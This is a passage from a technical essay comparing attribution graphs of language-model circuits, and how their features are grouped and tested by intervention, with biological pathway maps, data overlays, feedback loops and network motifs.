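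ADAG averages the similarities over many prompts and divides the neurons into clusters, but a person has to choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about capitals. Many neurons would apparently fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well as their own. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that each neuron is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, the clustering scored 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16.

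Some clusters affect the answer. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Disabling a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Disabling another, labelled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas". Most clusters had little effect on their own.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes the model give dangerous advice about pills, for which they had no hand-drawn circuit. Without intervention, 28% of the replies were harmful. Disabling a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%.

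### Probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to other prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model writes a few short sentences about the same concepts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The program then records which words each feature is most active on and assigns the feature a role by fixed rules:

- If it always peaks on the same content word, it detects that word.
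- If it peaks on several related content words, it represents a broader concept.
- If its activity is spread thinly over the sentence, it represents a relationship.
- If it peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a content word, and sits in a late enough layer, it promotes that content word.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher who disagrees with a grouping can find the rule behind it and change it. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules' thresholds on pilot circuits and didn't test how much the groupings depend on those thresholds.

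They compared the result for the Dallas prompt with the human version:

| | Human annotation | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Share of influence from prompt to output that passes through them | 30% | 53% |
| Swaps that produced "Austin" | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Each swap started with a question about another state, suppressed that state's features and activated the ones from the Dallas graph. Swaps with randomly chosen features never produced "Austin". The human version did almost as well with a twentieth of the features, which suggests that most of the other 437 weren't needed to change the answer. The average box in the automatic version contains 57 features, too many for most readers to check.

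The method did less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded 73% of the time between all pairs of states and 78% between characters and their authors, but only 19% between paintings and their painters. Random features scored at most 8% on any subject. All the questions had the same two-step form, so these results provide little evidence about prompts where nobody knows the steps in advance.

### Grouping by a language model

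Patel and colleagues use a language model to group features by their written descriptions. The model first forms groups, called supernodes, from the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges, renames or drops supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

Annotating graphs at this price lets researchers search for circuits they weren't expecting. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and looked at ten. They thought two were worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model went on to name the Flathead River, so it may have already represented the river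 when it wrote "Fork".

The grouping instructions also determine what a reader will never see. They forbid groups for grammatical patterns, to keep out features that respond to words like "of". But at least three of the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison with human annotation are about grammar, such as whether "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "is" or "are".

The method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing the features in the supernodes for these states and countries lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. These effects make it less likely that the language model simply filled in the expected step. It could have done so because its input includes the question and the likely answers, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

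The method failed on addition. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that language models add along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the others were named for something visible in the prompt, like a digit or the plus sign, or for the fact that the model was about to write a number.

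These supernodes still scored 87% on a test in which a language model picked which of ten features belonged to a group. A box labelled "digits" is easy to match with a feature that responds to digits. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful. Lander's complaint about biological networks applies here because a reader could follow every box in these graphs and learn nothing about how the model adds.

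### Whether people understand the result

None of these scores measures what a person learns from a finished graph. In the matching test, language models both write the descriptions and do the judging. ADAG's descriptions have a similar problem, because a language model reads each one and predicts the cluster's effects on the output. For eight clusters from the Dallas circuit, predictions based on a language model's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, compared with 0.65 for those based on a human expert's descriptions. The language model's descriptions may be better, or they may just be easier for a language model to use.

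Intervention tests are stronger evidence that a group affects the model's output, but the group's label can still be misleading. In the experiment on pills, disabling a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced harmful replies from 28% to zero. Arora and colleagues think this group is responsible for following instructions in general. Someone who trusted the label would expect the group to have little effect on a prompt about cooking.

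Researchers could test the graphs directly by asking people to use them to predict how the model's answer changes when a particular group of features is disabled, then running the model to check each prediction. Some participants would get a raw attribution graph, others a version with supernodes made by people, and others a version with supernodes made automatically. A fourth set should see only the prompt and the names of the groups, without any connections. On the Dallas question, this set might do as well as the rest, because anyone who knows American geography can guess what happens when the "Texas" group is disabled. The test would therefore need cases where that kind of guess is wrong, such as addition.

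## Showing measurements on a map

Biologists often want to show measurements on a pathway map, such as which genes became more or less active in a tumour. An overlay adds measured values to an existing map, usually by colouring the nodes, and leaves the arrows unchanged. SBGN doesn't assign meaning to colour, so an overlay can colour an SBGN map without changing what the map represents.

### From a table of numbers to coloured boxes

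Suppose a biologist has measured the RNA from 10,000 genes in a tumour and in healthy tissue. To show the measurements on a map, a program first has to match each gene to a node, but the table of measurements and the map may use identifiers from different databases. Pathview, which puts data on KEGG maps, can convert 12 types of gene or protein identifier and 21 types of small-molecule identifier (Luo and Brouwer, 2013, *Pathview*). PathVisio, a drawing program that works with WikiPathways, uses a conversion system called BridgeDb, which *PathVisio 3* describes. Some genes won't match any node. Reactome lists these on a separate tab, and the list can be long because Reactome doesn't yet cover every human protein.

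The program then converts the numbers to colours. Biologists usually give a change in gene activity as a log2 ratio, where +1 is a doubling, −1 is a halving and 0 is no change. If the colour range in Pathview runs from −1 to 1, the program treats anything above 1 as 1, according to the support thread *Pathview: visualization of data*. A doubling and a 64-fold increase then get the same colour. A wider range would separate them but hide smaller changes. With ten colours from −6 to 6, for example, each colour covers 1.2 units, so a doubling can look the same as no change.

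An unmeasured gene should also look different from one that stayed the same. Reactome leaves unmeasured molecules in their original colour, which works as long as the colour for "no change" isn't too similar to it.

If there are several conditions or time points, the program can show them one at a time or put a small chart in each node. Kerren and Schreiber point out that charts enlarge the nodes, which may then overlap. The web tool in *CPA* instead puts a narrow bar under each KEGG node, with one coloured segment per dataset.

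### One node for three genes

A node on a KEGG map can stand for several tens of genes with similar roles, according to Luo's user guide to *Pathview*, so the program may have several values but only one box to colour.

Suppose a node stands for three genes with log2 changes of +2, −2 and 0. The first gene is four times as active as before, the second is a quarter as active, and the third hasn't changed. Their average is 0, so the node looks the same as one where nothing happened. Pathview offers several other ways to combine the values:

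| Method | Genes at +2, −2 and 0 | Genes at 0, 0 and 0 | Genes at +0.7, +0.7 and +0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sum (the default) | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Largest change in either direction | 2 or −2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The sum also exaggerates changes in the same direction. In the last column, each gene rose by about 60%, but the node appears to have risen more than fourfold. Adding log ratios multiplies the changes together, so nodes with more genes tend to get stronger colours.

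In *How does pathview deal with enzyme with several coding genes?*, Luo (2014) answers a doctoral student who had run into both problems. One node stood for three genes with changes of −1.22, −0.118 and 1.645. Pathview gave it a value of about 0.3, even though two of the genes had changed more than twofold in opposite directions. On another node, two genes had fallen to about 30% and 6% of their earlier activity, but the combined value represented a fall to less than 2%.

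No single formula is right for every node, because the same log ratios can correspond to different overall changes. Suppose the genes at +2, −2 and 0 make interchangeable enzymes. If each gene started with one unit of RNA, the total rises from 3 units to 5.25. If the second gene started with ten units instead, the total falls from 12 to 7.5. If the three genes make parts of one complex that needs all of them, the second gene may limit the cell to a quarter of the complexes it had before.

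Escher, a web tool for maps of metabolic models, can combine gene measurements into a value for each reaction because the models record which genes each reaction needs. It adds the values for alternative enzymes and uses the mean or the minimum for parts of a single enzyme.

A node's label can also be misleading. When a box represents several genes, Pathview labels it with the most representative gene name, regardless of which gene's value sets the colour. In *Gene Symbol with Pathview*, the user abhinavbn chose to colour boxes by the maximum value among their genes, and a box labelled HDAC1 showed the value of a related gene, HDAC2.

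Reactome partly solves the problem by letting the reader zoom in for more detail. Rothfels and colleagues explain that in the zoomed-out view, a single colour shows the average across a complex's components, while zooming in reveals a separate bar for each measured component. The bars stay in the same order across time points, so the reader can follow each one. But a printed figure of the zoomed-out map shows only the average.

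Pathview can also split a node into its genes, but each gene may then inherit all the node's arrows. If an arrow runs from one three-gene node to another, splitting both nodes could turn it into nine arrows, even if biologists have tested only one of the nine pairs.

### Fixed maps and automatic layouts

Villaveces, Koti and Habermann (2015), in *Tools for visualization and analysis of molecular networks, pathways, and -omics data*, put the same measurements from colon cancer patients on maps of glycolysis in four programs:

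| Program | What the overlay was like |
|---|---|
| KEGG Mapper | A still image with the directions of the reactions, and enzyme numbers for labels |
| KEGGViewer | Gene names for labels and a way to step through conditions, but no directions |
| PathVisio | Several conditions on one map, with directions |
| Reactome | Glycolysis among its neighbouring pathways, which gave more context but could become crowded |

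In all of these programs, the nodes stay in the same place whatever the measurements are. A biologist who often uses KEGG's glycolysis map learns where pyruvate is, and can compare a tumour with healthy tissue by looking at the same spot on two copies of the map. The disadvantage is that a map shows only what its author included, so if the most important changes were in genes outside glycolysis, a glycolysis map wouldn't show them.

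Cytoscape, a general program for drawing networks, can arrange any network a biologist loads. Villaveces and colleagues used it and a similar program, Gephi, to draw a network of human and influenza proteins with 7,318 nodes and 296,659 edges. They also drew a smaller network of the proteins that interact with influenza and their immediate neighbours, with 3,362 nodes and 19,352 edges. Even the smaller network is unlikely to have a hand-drawn map. They tried several force-directed layouts and preferred one for the large network and another for separating clusters in the small one.

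Adding a few proteins to an automatic layout can move many of the others, so a reader comparing the two drawings may mistake a change in position for a change in the biology. *The identified requirements for the layout of signalling pathway hypergraphs* lists helping readers keep a mental map across layouts as a "novel and underexplored" requirement. To avoid the problem when comparing conditions, a biologist can arrange all the proteins once and then change only the colours.

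Pathview's KEGG view keeps the pathway's original arrangement, and its other view gives the same nodes and edges a new automatic layout. Luo and Brouwer think the first is better for interpreting the biology and the second for seeing how the network is connected.

### What biologists want from an overlay

*A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data* (Murray, McGee and Forbes, 2017) sorts eleven kinds of task into three groups, based on interviews with seven researchers, from a master's student to a distinguished professor. Attribute tasks include finding every gene that became more active and checking which study supports a link. Relationship tasks include finding everything downstream of a drug's target. Modification tasks include correcting errors and making a personal version of a map.

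An ordinary overlay works well for the first of these tasks. But all seven researchers stressed that it was important to understand how the molecules are connected, and colouring the nodes doesn't show this. Several also wanted to know how certain each connection was, which few programs showed. One exception was STRING, a database of protein interactions, which uses colour to show the kind of source behind a link. The interviews were few and open-ended, and Murray and colleagues don't claim their list is complete.

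The closest earlier work they found was a 2005 study by Saraiya, North and Duca, who interviewed life scientists and had biologists assess five popular pathway programs. The needs listed in the study included overlays in a form that makes biological sense, links to experiments with many conditions, and a way to see several pathways and their connections together. The programs tested are now very old, but interviewees in the later work described similar needs.

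Other studies tested how well people could read an overlay. Saraiya, Lee and North (2005) found that showing one time point at a time may be more accurate for tasks about a single time point, and for comparing nodes at two time points. The second experiment in *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools* compared three displays:

| Display | What it was good for |
|---|---|
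| One time point at a time, as node colours | Steadier performance across all the tasks |
| A small chart in every node | Studying one node and finding unusual nodes |
| A set of miniature maps, one for each time point | Seeing overall changes and finding interesting time points |

Murray and colleagues also cite an experiment by Archambault and Purchase, who found that a set of small maps worked best for following a change as it spread through a network. Participants did better when the layout had layers that ran in the same direction as the change. A set like this needs a fixed layout so that readers can find each node in the same place on every map.

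These tasks test whether people can find and compare values on a map, but they provide little evidence about whether people draw the right conclusions from those values.

### Coloured nodes and active connections

The most serious misreading of an overlay is to take a coloured node as evidence that its connections are active. Suppose a biologist puts RNA measurements on the map of the ERK chain, and both MEK and ERK turn red. The colours show only that the cells contain more RNA for both proteins, not that MEK is phosphorylating more ERK than usual. If the cells had received U0126, which blocks MEK, the boxes could be just as red even though MEK phosphorylated almost no ERK.

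The opposite mistake is also possible. EGF can activate the chain within minutes, before the cell has made much new protein. An RNA overlay from those minutes might show no colour on MEK or ERK, although both were very active.

Measuring the phosphates on ERK would help, because the colour would then show the protein's state instead of the amount of RNA. But even if ERK and ELK1 both had more phosphates than usual, other kinases might have added those on ELK1. The biologist could block MEK and see whether ELK1 loses its phosphates.

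Some pairs of red nodes will also be connected by chance. If a fifth of the molecules on the cell-cycle part of Kohn's map increased independently, about eight of its 203 interactions would join two red nodes (203 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Software can make the misreading more likely. When a user submits a list of genes, Reactome puts an orange box around every reaction in its pathway list that has at least one participant on the user's list. A reaction that needs four proteins gets the same box whether the user's list contains one of them or all four. Rothfels and colleagues also note that Reactome's reactions take place in a "generic human cell", so the tissue in the experiment may not carry out a highlighted reaction.

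Colouring the arrows is better if there are data for them. Escher can colour each reaction's arrow by its rate, which readers of metabolic maps often want to know. But these rates are often calculated by a model rather than measured, and the coloured arrow looks the same either way.

### Activations and interventions on a circuit diagram

Researchers can use a neural-network diagram to show how active each feature is on a prompt and how that activity changes after an intervention.

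For single features, inferring an active connection from an active node is more reliable than in biology. An active source with a nonzero virtual weight to a target does affect the target's input, at least in the replacement model. But this applies only to the prompt that produced the graph. If a researcher put activations from the prompt about Savannah on the Dallas graph, the arrows would still reflect the attention patterns of the Dallas prompt. The Texas box would probably be blank, and the Georgia features would have no box, like a gene that isn't on a pathway map.

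Activations are also hard to put on one colour scale. A feature with an activation of 6 isn't necessarily twice as important as one with an activation of 3, because features have no common unit. Researchers can show each activation as a percentage of the feature's normal activity on the prompt, but this doesn't work if the normal activity is zero.

Supernodes have the same problem as KEGG's multi-gene nodes. If an intervention leaves three features at 200%, 0% and 100% of their normal activity, the average is 100%, and the box appears unchanged. Changes can easily cancel out in Birardi and Paulo's automatically made boxes, which contain dozens of features each. Small bars inside each box, like Reactome's, would show when this happens.

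The figure in which Lindsey and colleagues report their inhibition tests on the Dallas circuit is a good example of an overlay. It repeats the simplified graph for each test, with the boxes in the same places, and shows how active the other boxes remained and which words the model then considered most likely. In the copy for the test on the Dallas features, the Texas box is weaker and the top answers are Albany and Sacramento. The parts of the figure have quite different sources:

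| Part of the figure | Source |
|---|---|
| The change to the Dallas features | The researchers' choice |
| The probabilities of Albany and Sacramento | Measurement of the original model's output |
| The remaining activity of the Texas box | Measurement after the change, summarised over several features |
| The arrows | Calculation in the replacement model, before any change |
| The names and contents of the boxes | The researchers' judgement |
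| The explanation that Dallas leads to Austin by way of Texas | Inference from all of the above |

The drop in the Texas box reflects the total influence of the Dallas features, including routes through features that the simplified graph leaves out. The arrow from Dallas to Texas represents only direct influence before any change. A reader could easily attribute the drop to that arrow alone, but the test shows only that the Dallas features influence the Texas features, not how much of that influence follows the arrow.

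The test also can't show that the weaker Texas features caused the change in the answer, since both could be separate results of inhibiting Dallas. The evidence for that step comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the Texas features directly.

The figure also leaves out features that the intervention activated. When the model switched to Albany, features that promote "Albany" presumably became active, but the original graph has no box for them because they were inactive on the unchanged prompt. Researchers could list these features beside the graph, much as Reactome lists the genes it can't place on its maps.

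## Why a wiring diagram does not determine behaviour

An overlay shows what a cell contained at the time of measurement, but biologists often want to know what the cell will do next, and the arrows on a map don't determine that. Two cells with the same molecules and interactions, and so the same map, can behave differently because their reactions differ in speed or in how sharply they respond to a change. A protein might settle at a constant level in one cell and rise and fall indefinitely in the other.

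### A loop of three molecules

Suppose molecule X makes a cell produce Y, Y makes it produce Z, and Z blocks the production of X. This is a negative feedback loop, because an increase in X eventually leads to less X. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts of the three molecules, a simple model of the loop is

d*x*/d*t* = *k*/(1 + *z*^*n*) − *x*

d*y*/d*t* = *x* − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *y* − *z*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which an amount changes. The last term means that the cell removes each molecule in proportion to its amount. The number *k* is the highest possible rate of producing X, and *n* sets how sharply Z shuts that production down. If *z* rises from 0.5 to 2, production halves when *n* is 1 but falls from 99.9% of its maximum to 0.1% when *n* is 10.

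The amounts stop changing when *x*, *y* and *z* are all equal and *k*/(1 + *z*^*n*) = *z*. Whether the loop stays at this steady state depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Near the steady state, a small rise in *z* lowers the production of X by *g* times as much, where *g* comes from the slope of the production term:

*g* = *k* × *n* × *z*^(*n*−1) / (1 + *z*^*n*)² = *n* × *z*^*n* / (1 + *z*^*n*)

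The second form follows because *k*/(1 + *z*^*n*) equals *z* at the steady state. Now let *u*, *v* and *w* be small displacements of *x*, *y* and *z*. They obey

d*u*/d*t* = −*g* × *w* − *u*, d*v*/d*t* = *u* − *v*, d*w*/d*t* = *v* − *w*

If all three displacements change in proportion to e^(*λt*), these equations become (*λ* + 1)*u* = −*g* × *w*, (*λ* + 1)*v* = *u* and (*λ* + 1)*w* = *v*. Combining them gives

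(*λ* + 1)³ = −*g*

This has one real solution, *λ* = −1 − *g*^(1/3), which is always negative. The other two solutions are complex and represent oscillations. Their real part is −1 + *g*^(1/3)/2, and the oscillations die away if it is negative and grow if it is positive. It is positive when *g*^(1/3) exceeds 2, so the steady state is unstable when *g* exceeds 8.

| *n* | *k* | Steady value of *z* | *g* | After a small disturbance |
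|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.53 | 3.4 | Settles |
| 9 | 10 | 1.24 | 7.9 | Settles slowly |
| 10 | 10 | 1.22 | 8.8 | Oscillates |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 5.0 | Settles |

The diagram is the same in all four rows. With *n* = 4, each swing is about 30% as large as the one before. With *n* = 10 and *k* = 10, the swings at first grow by about 12% per cycle, then level off at a constant size.

Since *g* is always smaller than *n*, this loop can't oscillate at any *k* unless *n* is above 8. The speeds of the steps also matter. If the cell makes and removes Z ten times faster, so that d*z*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *z*), the steady state doesn't move, but *g* now has to exceed 24.2 for the loop to oscillate. The threshold rises because a very fast step adds little delay, and the loop can't overshoot without delay.

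### Switches and oscillators in cells

The number of steps in a loop also matters. Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, point out that a negative feedback loop of two components can produce only oscillations that die away, while a loop of three can sustain them. They describe a test of this theory in which Elowitz and Leibler built a loop of three genes in bacteria, each repressing the next. According to the theory, the proteins needed to be unstable and have roughly equal lifetimes, so Elowitz and Leibler engineered them that way. Individual bacteria then made a fluorescent protein in a regular rhythm.

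Positive feedback can produce a switch. Suppose a protein R activates an enzyme that makes the cell produce more R. As an outside signal gets stronger, R stays low until the signal passes a critical strength, then jumps to a high level. If the signal then weakens, R may stay high, because R now maintains its own production. Tyson and colleagues call the switch a toggle if it can turn back off, which happens only at a weaker signal than the one that turned it on. For signals between those two strengths, R can be high or low depending on the cell's history, so a reader couldn't work out the level of R even from a complete diagram with every rate written on it.

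The one-line map also leaves out feedback in the ERK chain: active ERK can inhibit SOS, near the start of the chain. Boris Kholodenko modelled this in 2000. According to the summary accompanying his runnable simulation on JWS Online, *kholodenko2000_Fig2A*, such a loop can make ERK phosphorylation oscillate. The predicted period ranges from minutes to hours, and the share of ERK that is phosphorylated can swing between its base level and almost 100%.

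Kholodenko's explanation also shows how a cell could produce a response as steep as *n* = 10 even if no single molecule is that sensitive. The sensitivities of the cascade's levels multiply, so if each of the three kinases turned a 1% rise in its input into a 2% rise in its output, the whole cascade would turn a 1% rise into a rise of about 8%.

*A feedback approach to bifurcation analysis in biochemical networks with many parameters* (2007) uses a slightly altered version of this model, with five equations and 20 parameters. At the starting values, the cascade quickly settles. A search program found nearby values that make it oscillate, with 11 of the 20 parameters changed by more than 20%. The paper calls the changes relatively small and says all are within the physiological range, though several are about fivefold. The total amounts of the three kinases hardly changed, so an overlay of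 protein levels would look almost the same for the settling and oscillating versions.

A cascade may not need a feedback arrow to oscillate. Mathematicians have proved that a standard model of the same three kinases can oscillate for some parameter values, although no later kinase acts on an earlier one. While MEK is bound to ERK, it isn't available to the enzymes that add or remove its own phosphates, so the amount of ERK affects MEK, one level up. The equations therefore contain a feedback loop that most people wouldn't draw in the diagram.

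### One motif with many behaviours

In the early 2000s, Uri Alon and his colleagues suggested that biologists could understand large networks through their recurring small patterns. They called a pattern a network motif if it occurs more often in the real network than in randomly rewired versions of that network. According to *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, biologists often take a motif's frequency as evidence that evolution selected it for a specific function.

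The best-known example is the feedforward loop, in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y. *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns in the yeast* notes that in bacteria this motif helps genes respond to persistent signals rather than brief ones. Suppose Z responds only when X is present and Y is above 0.5, and Y rises from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e^(−*t*) while X is present. X must then last 0.69 time units to activate Z, so a pulse of 0.5 units, which brings Y only to 0.39, has no effect. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, however, Z responds at once and stays active for a while after X has gone. The same arrows can therefore filter out brief pulses or prolong them, depending on how X and Y combine to activate Z.

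Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, studied another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors each regulate the same two genes. They found four variants in yeast, added a fifth, and modelled each with about 30 equations. They supplied the two inputs at steady levels, then as simultaneous one-hour pulses, then as pulses one after the other. In one variant each output followed an input, in another an output needed both inputs, and in another either input was enough. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

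That conclusion partly reflects how little the diagrams showed. Most of the variants differ in which arrows activate and which inhibit, so drawing that distinction would give them different diagrams. Stronger evidence comes from the pair that differ only in whether they need both inputs or either one. An Activity Flow map with AND and OR symbols would distinguish these two, but it still wouldn't show how high the response rises or when it peaks, both of which varied with the reaction rates.

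Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, tested every possible circuit of three genes in a model where each gene is either on or off. Each gene's rule specifies on or off for each of the eight combinations of the three genes' states, so a circuit is defined by 24 such values, and there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, circuits. These have only 104 different wiring diagrams. They defined a function as a starting state paired with the unchanging state that the circuit reaches from it, or a combination of such pairs. Every diagram had at least 12 functions, and the one with every possible arrow had 28,990.

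Payne and Wagner also don't distinguish activation from inhibition in their diagrams, and they say that adding signs might bring some diagrams below 12 functions. Oddly, their definition gives the feedforward loop 64 functions, the same number as three genes with no arrows between them.

### What the wiring rules out

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, studied the same 104 diagrams and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked how many separate end states a circuit can have, and whether it stops or keeps cycling, rather than which genes end up on. A feedforward loop has only one end state, which it reaches from any starting state, whatever rules its genes follow. A feedback loop of three genes can have several end states, or cycle through two, three or six states, depending on the rules.

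The two studies are consistent. A feedforward loop can reach any of eight end states from any of eight starting states, which accounts for Payne and Wagner's 64 functions. But under any given set of rules it has only one end state, so it can't act as a memory. The wiring limits how many lasting behaviours a circuit can have, and the rules determine which ones it has.

This also holds outside on–off models, as long as each molecule settles to one level when its inputs are constant. In a network without loops, at least one molecule has no other molecule acting on it, so it settles when the network's input is constant. The molecules that depend only on that one then settle, and so on down the network, so the network can't keep up a rhythm or store a memory. The biologist René Thomas proposed more specifically that a network needs a positive loop to have more than one stable state and a negative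 loop to sustain an oscillation. Mathematicians later proved versions of both rules for broad classes of equations. A loop with an even number of inhibitions is positive, so two genes that repress each other can form a switch.

These rules give necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. For example, the loop in the worked example is negative but still settles when *n* is 4. The rules apply to loops in the equations, including loops the map doesn't show, which is why the kinase cascade can oscillate without a drawn feedback arrow. A biologist who relies on the rules therefore has to be confident that the map has no missing arrows.

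Motif frequencies are weaker evidence. Ahnert and Fink examined how often 13 motifs occur in four networks, including gene networks in fruit flies and sea urchins, and found that motifs that allow many end states or cycles tended to be rare. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* similarly finds that feedforward loops are stable and common, while three-node feedback loops are prone to oscillate and are rare. But stability can't be the whole reason some motifs are common, because all eight ways to assign activation and inhibition to a feedforward loop are equally stable, and only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast.

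Whether a motif looks unusually common also depends on how researchers build the random networks they compare against. Ingram and colleagues describe an analysis in which the bi-fan, not the feedforward loop, was the most over-represented pattern in both *E. coli* and yeast when the random networks accounted for physical distance. Using motifs to work out what a circuit can't do is safer than inferring a purpose from how common they are.

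### Adding behaviour to a map

The simplest addition to a wiring diagram is a time course, which plots the amount of each molecule against time. For the three-molecule loop, two small graphs beside the diagram would show that one version settles and the other doesn't. A time course covers only one set of values, so biologists also draw diagrams showing which values lead to which behaviour.

The three-molecule loop has a simple diagram of this kind. At the boundary *g* = 8, so *z*^*n* = 8/(*n* − 8), and the steady-state equation gives the production rate above which the loop oscillates:

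| Sharpness *n* | Oscillates when *k* is above |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | Never |
| 9 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 2.0 |

Tyson and colleagues use a related diagram that plots a response against signal strength. Their largest example treats the size of a growing cell as the signal and the activity of a kinase complex that drives division as the response. A newborn cell has size 0.73 and low kinase activity. As it grows, the low-activity state disappears and the cell starts to copy its DNA. At size 1.25 the next steady state disappears too, and kinase activity rises sharply and then collapses. The cell divides at 1.46, which returns each half to 0.73. The wiring diagram for the same system includes every protein involved but doesn't show why these events happen in this order.

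Some predictions from such diagrams have held up. A model of budding yeast predicted that a toggle switch governs the start and finish of the cell cycle, and a later experiment found that the same yeast cells could be stable in either of two states.

Biologists can also attach a simulation to the map. BioSimulations' *Browse simulation projects* offers Kholodenko's model packaged with its SBML file, run instructions and results, so a reader who doubts an oscillation can change a rate and rerun the model.

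Executable diagrams go further because the drawing is the program. *On Statecharts for Biology* (Fisher and Harel, 2010) describes a language that David Harel invented for engineering. A box is a possible state, such as a cell at rest, and an arrow shows which event causes a move to another state. Boxes can contain smaller boxes, and a dashed line separates parts that run at the same time. Software turns the chart into code and runs many copies at once, one for each cell.

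In a model of the developing mouse pancreas, the simulated cells formed a structure resembling the real organ, and the structure disappeared when the researchers disabled the aorta. Another study used a program to check whether biologists' account of how cells choose their fates in a tissue of the worm *C. elegans* was consistent with many earlier experiments. The worm model also predicted new interactions between signalling pathways, which experiments confirmed. Confirmed predictions are better evidence for a model than a resemblance, because the modellers may have aimed for the resemblance.

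Fisher and Harel consider it an advantage that these charts need little information about amounts and reaction rates. That makes them practical when nobody has measured the rates, but a chart without numbers is the same whether *n* = 4 or *n* = 10.

A large map often has too many parts to simulate, so modellers may cut it down to a core. Quiñones-Valles, Sánchez-Osorio and Martínez-Antonio (2014), in *Dynamical Modeling of the Cell Cycle and Cell Fate Emergence in Caulobacter*, did this for a bacterium that divides into one cell that swims and one that attaches to a surface. Their full network has 153 nodes and 212 edges. They removed the nodes that don't regulate anything else, which left 13 nodes and 27 edges.

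They then gave each node a rule. For example, the cell makes the protein DnaA at the next step if CtrA and CcrM are both active and GcrA and DnaA are both inactive. One part of the core repeated a cycle that matched the known order of events in cell division. Another had two end states, which matched the two cell types.

Removing nodes that regulate nothing is safe, because they can't be in a loop. Quiñones-Valles and colleagues then make a riskier simplification by splitting the core in two and giving each half its own copy of CtrA, on the grounds that the halves run at different speeds. CtrA belongs to both halves, so the split also cuts any loop that runs from one half to the other and back.

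### Loops in generated text

During one pass through a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, information moves from earlier layers and words to later ones, never back. An attribution graph therefore has no loops, and a single pass can't oscillate or settle into one of several stable states.

This limits the comparison between the feedforward loop in the Dallas graph and those in cells. In a bacterium, the loop can filter out brief signals because Y takes time to build up, and this is its best-known use in cells. A prompt doesn't switch on and off during a pass, so the Dallas circuit has no brief signals to filter, even though its wiring is the same.

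Loops appear when the model generates text, because each token it chooses is added to the prompt for the next run. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and can read only the most recent 1,000. There are finitely many possible windows of 1,000 tokens, and each one always leads to the same next window, so the model must eventually stop or repeat itself. Payne and Wagner's circuits must settle or cycle for the same reason, but they have only eight states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^4,699 windows, so this guarantee is almost no help in predicting real text.

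Language models that always choose the most probable token sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Positive feedback is a likely reason, since each repetition gives the model another example of the pattern to copy. An attribution graph of one repetition would show features for the phrase promoting its next word, but not how the repetition started or what would end it.

To study the loop, researchers would need graphs for several successive tokens, joined where each output enters the next prompt. A token's internal activity doesn't change when later tokens arrive, unlike the activity of a protein in a feedback loop. Each pass adds new nodes, and attention can carry information from the old nodes to later positions. Researchers can also test the loop by replacing one generated token and letting the model continue. If sampling is random, they have to repeat the test many times, because two continuations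 can differ even when no token is replaced.

### What an attribution graph holds fixed

Within a single pass, the main difficulty is that an attribution graph is a linear description of a nonlinear model. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both the model's attention patterns and its normalisation, a step that divides a layer's activity by a measure of its overall size. With both held fixed, a source's direct effect on a target's input is proportional to the source's activation. This loses nothing on the original prompt, where the frozen values are the real ones, but after an intervention the real values may differ from the frozen ones.

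In an invented example, an attention head, the unit that carries information between positions, can read from "Dallas" or from one other word that contributes nothing. Let *a* be the activity of the Dallas features, with 1 as normal. The head's score is 2*a* for "Dallas" and 0 for the other word, so the share of attention on "Dallas" is e^(2*a*)/(e^(2*a*) + 1), which is 0.88 when *a* is 1. The head passes on *a* times that share, but the graph keeps the share at 0.88 even when *a* changes.

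| Activity *a* | Graph's prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| −1 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 4.00 |

At *a* = −1, the graph predicts more than seven times the real effect. The head has largely stopped attending to "Dallas", so the negative activity has little effect on the output. The graph also slightly underestimates the effect of small changes. Near the normal value, the output changes by about 1.09 for each unit of *a*, not 0.88, because increasing *a* also makes the head attend more to "Dallas". Freezing attention therefore leaves out one of the ways *a* affects the output, even where the model is close to linear.

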